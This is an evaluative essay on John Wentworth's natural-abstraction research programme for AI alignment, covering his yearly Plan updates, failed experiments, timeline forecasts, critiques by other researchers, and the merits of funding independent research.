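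Selling a product was part of the test, because users would quickly notice if the controls did not match their concepts. Wentworth also planned to influence AI companies this way. He thought that if his methods controlled a network much better than prompting did, the companies would copy them or offer to buy them, and he would not have to persuade anyone.

They tried to "speedrun" the project by taking the easiest and crudest option at each step. Wentworth did not really expect this to work, but thought a failure would at least be informative. After three to four months, the editor worked badly and they had learned little. He called the project "a pretty major mistake".

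The failure is hard to interpret. Wentworth said the editor did about as well as the digits experiment but that he had set a much higher standard. He now wanted to move one person's head, whereas before, any natural-looking change had been enough. With shortcuts taken at every step, a bad edit could also have come from the theory, the network or any of the shortcuts. The failure is therefore weak evidence against natural latents, though it does show that having the mathematics did not make it easy to apply.

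In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. People who simulate fluids at several scales have to work out which averages of the small-scale motion matter at larger scales, and program each level by hand. Natural latents ought to supply those averages automatically. A simulator that used them could be far faster for the same accuracy, which would make it a valuable product and a convincing test of the theory. The work produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image generator, but the 2025 update of *The Plan* reports no product from it.

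They work with images because Wentworth wants to know how networks represent the physical world. Text consists of words, which are already human concepts, so a pattern connecting the words "human" and "dog" has a complicated relationship to actual humans and dogs. He considers the field's focus on language models a mistake, but several researchers disagreed. One argued that the laws governing how networks learn should look much the same for any kind of data. Another found images messier than text, since a picture is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle. Wentworth replied that he wants to understand the step from raw data to concepts. That is a good reason for him to use images, but a weaker reason for everyone else to switch.

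### The Plan, year by year

Wentworth calls his strategy for alignment the Plan, and updates it around the end of each year. In the 2023 version, researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret neural networks reliably. They would then look through an AI's concepts for a good goal and point the AI's own problem-solving machinery at it. In 2021 he had planned to aim directly for an AI that learns human values, but a year later he decided that researchers would have to look inside AIs to find out which goals their concepts can express.

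In 2021 Wentworth gave the Plan a better than even chance of working in time. He expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years, and thought that within about five years alignment researchers would have a shared paradigm, meaning an agreed set of questions and tools.

The 2022 update was more optimistic still. Wentworth said he had privately estimated eight years, about three for the core theory and five for the theory-practice gap, and he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory was going considerably faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

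He had also spent less time than planned on both. He regretted accepting almost every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, and he had spent much of the rest of the year training newcomers and writing introductory material. Each experiment took him a few days or a couple of weeks, so he spent most of his research time on theory.

By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that a shared paradigm would arrive soon. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and expected to do more of the work himself, with a narrower group. A reader, citing the 2022 warning, asked how the gap between theory and practice had since compared with his expectations. Wentworth answered that it had been about as hard to bridge as he expected. He worried more that results from today's networks would not apply to later ones.

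I would take the warning more seriously now than Wentworth did in 2022.

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added several theoretical results, including a simple coherence theorem and a model of human values, but the editor and the fluid work failed. The theory has also fallen behind the eight-year schedule, which allowed until about the end of 2024 for the core concepts. The schedule was never exact, because he expected theory and practice to overlap, but in 2025 his main task was still to find the next theoretical foothold.

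### Estimates of productivity

At the end of 2024, Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. The two thought they would need a further three- to fourfold gain to feel they were basically on track. By these estimates, being on track would take 9 to 12 times what Wentworth could do alone.

Wentworth thought the further gain was plausible, especially if experiments began to give regular feedback on the theory. He also said that their results already far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. These are his estimates of his own work, and he did not explain how he measured productivity. The threefold gain is an argument for funding Lorell, but a funder could not check it. His admission that they were well short of the necessary pace is more credible, because it did not help his case for funding.

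### The 2024 forecasts

How much the slow pace matters depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. In December 2024, Wentworth's best guess was that the excitement over the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, was very overblown, though he wasn't very confident. If he was right, human-level AI would still need one more advance as big as the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and would be perhaps ten years away. An AI winter, a collapse of interest and investment, would also be likely within about a year. If he was wrong, AI might be able to improve itself without human help in two to three years.

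80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes how expectations cooled during 2025 while the systems steadily became more useful. No AI winter came, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

Wentworth predicted a winter only if the excitement was overblown, so the absence of a winter is evidence that the excitement was not overblown. He gave no exact probabilities, but suppose someone had thought it 60% likely that the excitement was overblown, with a 70% chance of a winter in that case and no chance otherwise. After a year without a winter, they should have thought it about 31% likely that the excitement was overblown. Wentworth's forecast of two to three years, for the case where the excitement was not overblown, is still open because that period ends between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

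Wentworth did not return to these forecasts in the 2025 update. He wrote that if time is short, people will have to hand some alignment research to AI, but will still need enough understanding to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. He therefore planned to keep doing foundational work until very late. In 2021 he had said he would change strategy when human-level AI was 18 to 24 months away. On the shorter of his 2024 timelines, that point would come no later than mid-2026.

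### His advice on research

In *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor*, Wentworth advises authors to explain how they actually came to believe something, rather than assemble a justification afterwards. His own reports follow this advice closely. The September 2021 report includes the abandoned idea and the couch, and he disclosed the image editor's failure himself.

He was less consistent in following his own advice on planning. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he recommends working on problems that stand in the way of many different plans. His long focus on abstraction fits this advice well. The essay uses the example of someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940, who should build prototypes quickly, measure everything possible and track down the cause of any strange result. He and Lorell built the image editor quickly but learned little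 about why it failed.

A third post, *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, warns that experiments often measure something other than what the experimenter intended. Wentworth applies this rule strictly to other people's work, including work that seems to support him.

### Outside evidence on shared concepts

Other researchers have found signs that networks converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that as networks become larger and more capable, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even if one network learned from images and another from text. Models can also represent a piece of text as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jack Morris and coauthors translated embeddings from one model to another without any examples of the same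 text in both.

In a discussion on *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, someone asked Wentworth whether the 2025 paper was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. He replied that it technically was, but that the right way to think about it was "it's probably irrelevant". He assumes by default that the researchers behind any experimental machine learning paper are not measuring what they think they are. Blee-Goldman then asked what better-controlled evidence would change his mind, perhaps a comparison between English and another language.

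Wentworth's reply seems too dismissive, because the natural abstraction hypothesis would have looked much worse if networks had organised the same data in completely different ways. But convergence has other possible causes. Language models learn from similar collections of human writing and mostly share the same basic design, so they could organise it in similar ways even if a very different kind of mind would not.

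The results also provide little evidence about natural latents in particular. Two networks can both represent two pictures of dogs as similar without either having a variable that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. To test for a natural latent, a researcher would have to divide the data into parts, propose a variable and check both conditions. A failure to find similar representations would not refute the main theorem either, because the theorem allows one network's latent to be present in another's in a form that is very hard to extract.

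Robert Adragna, who studied the hypothesis during a fellowship at the agent foundations group Dovetail, raises another difficulty. A collection of dogs may have a natural latent for "dog", but so may any smaller group of those dogs, based on whatever its members share. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. Most of these groups do not match any concept people use, and the theory does not yet predict which of the many latents an advanced AI would learn.

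## How supporters and skeptics judge the work and the funding

Two 2023 reviews examined Wentworth's mathematics in detail. The reviewers liked the direction of his research more than its results, and some of their objections still apply to the theory of natural latents that he and Lorell developed afterwards.

### The reviews of 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner checked their understanding of the theory with Wentworth in person. They also wrote full proofs of two theorems that he had published only as sketches. They thought he had made significant conceptual progress on an important subject, but they did not accept his estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

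One gap was that the theorems didn't address how a mind stores a concept. They are about information, and in information theory a scrambled file contains as much information as the original, even if nobody could ever unscramble it. Two minds could therefore share a concept in Wentworth's sense without either being able to translate the other's version. Wentworth agreed and said he had spent most of the past month on this problem.

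The definitions also depend on how one divides a system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position then reveals which side both are on, so the information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance alone does not reveal the side. Wentworth replied that physical effects are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into small regions of space. The reviewers were unconvinced, since physicists use centres of mass all the time. A physicist in the discussion said that researchers face the same problem when they try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction, and that several of them also rely on locality. Wentworth's answer is therefore reasonable, though he had not shown that it solves the problem for his theorems.

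Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorems describe infinite limits, and so do not cover most useful concepts, which matter only over limited distances. The rotation of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside the machine, but noise wipes out all trace of it long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed again, and admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. He also conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called it basically proven that distant parts of the world have short summaries, because the theorems did not show that the summaries were short.

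Jenner and his fellow reviewers wanted more precise statements, more experiments and more use of other people's research. Wentworth answered that academics often formalise ideas too early because they need to defend them, whereas he was trying to find the right ideas quickly. The reviewers had some sympathy with this, but thought that more precision would help him find those ideas faster. Their view is supported by a proof Wentworth mentioned at the end of 2022, which was meant to show that natural abstractions lead to a simple family of probability distributions. He later told the reviewers that the proof was wrong, and that he was 80% confident the claim itself was false.

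Nate Soares of MIRI was harsher, calling Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming", although he had pursued the same goal and wanted Wentworth to succeed. He had questioned Wentworth at length, including during a trip that took about 36 hours because of airline problems.

Soares's clearest example concerned Wentworth's work on markets. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because they turn down certain gains. For example, one deal might cost Alice $1 and give Bob $3, and a second might reverse the roles. Alice would veto the first and Bob would veto the second, although both deals together would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that sensible traders would accept both and even things out between themselves, or would sign a contract before they knew who would benefit first. Wentworth changed his mind during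 the conversation.

Soares then examined a theorem about redundant information. In one example, a coin with an unknown bias is tossed many times, and then one toss at a time is repeatedly picked and redrawn at random, given all the others. With infinitely many tosses, the bias can always be worked out from the other tosses. With 100 tosses, a long enough run of unlikely draws will eventually make a coin biased towards tails look like one biased towards heads, and the original information is lost. The theorem therefore applied only to infinite collections. Soares had hoped it would explain concepts such as "window", and he objected that there are only finitely many windows.

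Soares's deepest objection was to Wentworth's generalisation of an old result in statistics. The original result shows that if a short summary of some data keeps all the data's information about a hidden quantity, the data must follow a probability distribution of a simple form. Soares replied that the existence of the short summary itself needed explaining. Wentworth had assumed that one would exist whenever the hidden quantity was simple, which is false. For example, when measurements of a single number have errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces frequent extreme values, no summary much shorter than the full list of measurements keeps all their information about that number. Wentworth thanked him and called the problem a "great big gap".

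Soares's main complaint was about the gap between Wentworth's theorems and the English claims built on them. Researchers rely on one another to know exactly what their results support, and he thought Wentworth was eroding that trust. He was still enthusiastic about the research overall, because he thought good intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about one's own theorems.

### What natural latents changed

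The approximate theorem of late 2023 largely resolves the objection about infinity. It gives useful bounds for two batches of 100 coin tosses, the kind of finite result that Soares had asked for but not received. Wentworth and Lorell also state their conditions and proofs far more precisely than Wentworth did in the posts that Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed.

The objections about storage and about dividing the world into parts remain, because the new theorem has the same limits. A version of Soares's point about summaries also still applies, because the theorem shows what follows if a natural latent exists, but not how often the world contains one, or why. The theorem also does not address his suspicion that a definition loose enough to include windows will allow a great many abstractions, and that each mind's design and training will determine which ones it uses.

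One of the three reviewers later stood by the criticisms but regretted not making the basic disagreement clearer, since Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than his own view. He also had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than in 2023.

### The comments on the 2025 update

The discussion under Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) was just as divided. One reader, who had spent several months studying language and animal communication, saw little progress given how close Wentworth and Lorell had said they were. The reader thought they had jumped from a few examples to a general theory when they should have studied many particular words and built up slowly. Their theory groups a particular tree with the general category "tree", although students of semantics learn to separate the two at the start. The reader had not followed the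 work closely since mid-2024, so the criticism applies mainly to the early posts on natural latents.

A second reader agreed but was harsher, describing the results as a slightly better understanding of "extremely toy cases". The reader compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. The reader guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts, and might have accepted an estimate of 1,000 but not 100.

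Both critics still rated Wentworth highly as an alignment thinker. The first ranked his philosophical writing on alignment third, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, but placed his alignment research somewhat lower. The second thought he was very likely among the ten people who had publicly shown the best understanding of alignment. A funder could accept these rankings and still doubt that natural latents will prove useful, because even the best researchers in a small, young field can have a wrong theory.

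The second reader also attacked the last step of the Plan, in which researchers point an AI's problem-solving machinery at a goal of their choice. This critic asked whether any small change to the brain of a clever person alone on an island for 50 years could make them spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. The person would keep asking why they were bothering, the critic argued, and removing that habit might also remove the open-ended curiosity they need to solve the problem. Another reader replied that people can easily make plans for goals they do not hold, which suggests that the ability to plan is fairly separate from the goals. The critic accepted this for periods of about ten minutes, and after a few hours' thought became slightly more hopeful about longer ones.

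If the critic is right, the Plan could fail even if the theory of abstraction succeeds. Researchers might use the theory to read an AI's concepts, but they would need another way to change the AI's goals.

### The case against long-term independent research

In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, two managers described general doubts about independent research. Adam Gleave thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He supported a year of independent work by Adam Shimi partly because Shimi had a PhD, talked with Evan Hubinger for about an hour a week and eventually wanted a job at an organisation. Daniel Eth recommended a third grant to the AI forecasting researcher Tegan McCaslin. He worried most that an independent researcher's work would drift away from the field's real concerns and become nearly worthless. He also thought independent researchers get too little feedback,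 and that good work often goes unread because no organisation circulates it.

Isolation is the weakest of these objections in Wentworth's case. He has worked closely with Lorell, trained newcomers and argued with some of the best-informed people in the field. He had no supervisor, but a colleague spent a 36-hour journey going through his theorems, which few supervisors would do for a junior colleague.

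Wentworth has also had plenty of criticism, and he often accepts it, but much of it came late. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their proofs about a year and a half after he posted the sketches, and in the meantime he had hoped that a mathematician would tidy up another part of the theory. Colleagues or referees might have found the faults sooner. Software that proves theorems could now shorten that kind of delay, but someone still has to judge whether a theorem supports the claims made from it. Soares's main complaint was that the theorem about redundant information did not seem to support what Wentworth said about the world, though he did not doubt that the theorem was true.

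A few other researchers have taken up the work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time, and names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. The research it lists includes Eisenstat's own theory of concepts, called condensation, and a paper on causality between levels of abstraction that Eisenstat co-wrote with Scott Garrabrant and Lang, the 2023 reviewer. It also lists work by Huh and colleagues on convergence between networks, which did not grow out of Wentworth's ideas.

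Selection theorems are better evidence of influence. Nayebi and an LTFF-funded fellow have built on Wentworth's approach, and Adragna and others at Dovetail have worked on his questions. Some of the interest is critical. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis, grew out of a conversation at an agent foundations fellowship that the LTFF also funded. Much of this activity therefore shares a funder with Wentworth. It is clearer evidence of his influence on agent foundations than of any use outside the field.

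Eth's worry about drift is harder to assess, because Wentworth thinks the field itself has drifted.

### Wentworth's "Postmortem" on the field

In December 2024 Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. It opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thought most alignment researchers were doing the same, choosing problems on which they could make visible progress and avoiding the ones that would decide whether advanced AI is safe. He proposed recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems, especially physicists, who in his experience can find a way to approach problems that leave others stuck.

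One critic applied the streetlight joke to agent foundations itself, arguing that its theorists prove precise results about toy models but have no way to find out whether the models resemble real AI. Physicists succeed, the critic said, largely because experiments show them when a theory is wrong. When they have no experiments, as in string theory, they can argue for decades over whether elegant mathematics describes anything. The critic later admitted to putting this too strongly, but Wentworth has gotten few clear answers from his own experiments, so the comparison with string theory still has some force.

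The same critic doubted that minds adopt natural concepts just because those concepts are available. Temperature and pressure are standard examples of natural abstractions, yet nobody in 1600 had a correct formal version of either. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, they lacked these formal concepts for 99.8% of that time. People did know hot from cold, which weakens the example, but it still suggests that an AI and its designers could live in the same world and use different concepts to describe it for a long time.

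A defender replied that natural abstractions remain relevant whatever kind of AI arrives. For example, a researcher might find activity inside a language model whenever it deceives someone. The same activity might appear when the model is only thinking about a deceptive person, so the researcher first needs a good account of what deception is. This is a strong argument for studying concepts, but it does not show that natural latents are the right account of them.

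Wentworth had praised the ILIAD conference as a rare example of good research. One of its organisers was flattered but uneasy. The organiser shared some of his concerns but thought it silly to dismiss whole areas of work. To the organiser, research on having AIs debate each other under human supervision seemed vitally important, and alarming demonstrations of what models can do had probably influenced policy more than deep theory had.

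### The case for paying for it anyway

A funder can disagree with the "Postmortem" and still think the field should include people like its author. Another reader of the post, who is usually critical of agent foundations, still wanted Wentworth to have funding because some evidence from current AI systems seemed to fit the natural abstraction hypothesis. A different reader argued for funding individuals instead of tangible projects, since hard research can look like a string of failures until it produces a result.

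The work is also cheap by the fund's standards. In the 2021 report, Gleave gave a rule of thumb for what he would pay for extra hours from a typical junior safety researcher. He would be very excited to pay $50 an hour, weakly in favour at $100 and inclined against at $200, and could go four times higher or lower depending on the person. Wentworth's $35,000 grant paid for a project he expected to take six months, which is about $34 an hour for a 40-hour week. The $180,000 stipend comes to about $87 an hour. Both rates would be acceptable under Gleave's rule even for a typical junior researcher, and the managers thought Wentworth was much better than that.

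University researchers can drift away from the most important questions too. In the same report Gleave supported a PhD student who had published in *Science* but had not yet worked directly on the long-term future. He saw about a 25% chance that the student would not switch to such work within three years, because people tend to get hired to continue what they have already been doing, and he would regret the grant in that case. Eth thought many academics would dismiss McCaslin's comparisons of evolution and machine learning as too speculative. Independent researchers can work on the question they think matters most from the first day, which is an advantage if they have chosen well.

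### The trouble with judging from Wentworth

The LTFF funded Wentworth because he already stood out, so his record is weak evidence of what a typical independent researcher would achieve. The same 2021 round supported several others working outside an institution. Shimi received $60,000 and McCaslin $80,401. Logan Strohl received $80,000 to develop a method for investigating confusing questions, though Oliver Habryka thought the work would quite probably produce little of value. Marc-Everin Carauleanu, almost unknown to the managers, received $2,491 to study the evolution of altruism.

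With Wentworth's $35,000, these grants total $257,892. If his was the only one of the five to succeed, a fair estimate of what that success cost the fund would be the whole sum. If several succeeded, independent research would look much better than it does from Wentworth's record alone. The managers picked him in advance, so his later reputation is not just luck noticed in hindsight. But that reputation rests partly on the opinions of the same circle of researchers who recommended him.

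Skeptics would also have difficulty drawing a conclusion about the funding if natural latents never help anyone align an AI, because the fault may lie with the subject and not with the way Wentworth was paid. Soares worked on the same problem at MIRI, with a salary and colleagues who understood it, and wrote that his own directions "didn't pan out". One case proves little, but it gives no reason to think that an institution would have solved the problem sooner.

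Soares was also an evaluator in the SFF round that recommended Wentworth's 2025 grant. The published results do not show how individual evaluators voted. He may have supported the grant, since his review ended with enthusiasm for the research, or the support may have come entirely from evaluators who thought more highly of the theorems than he did.
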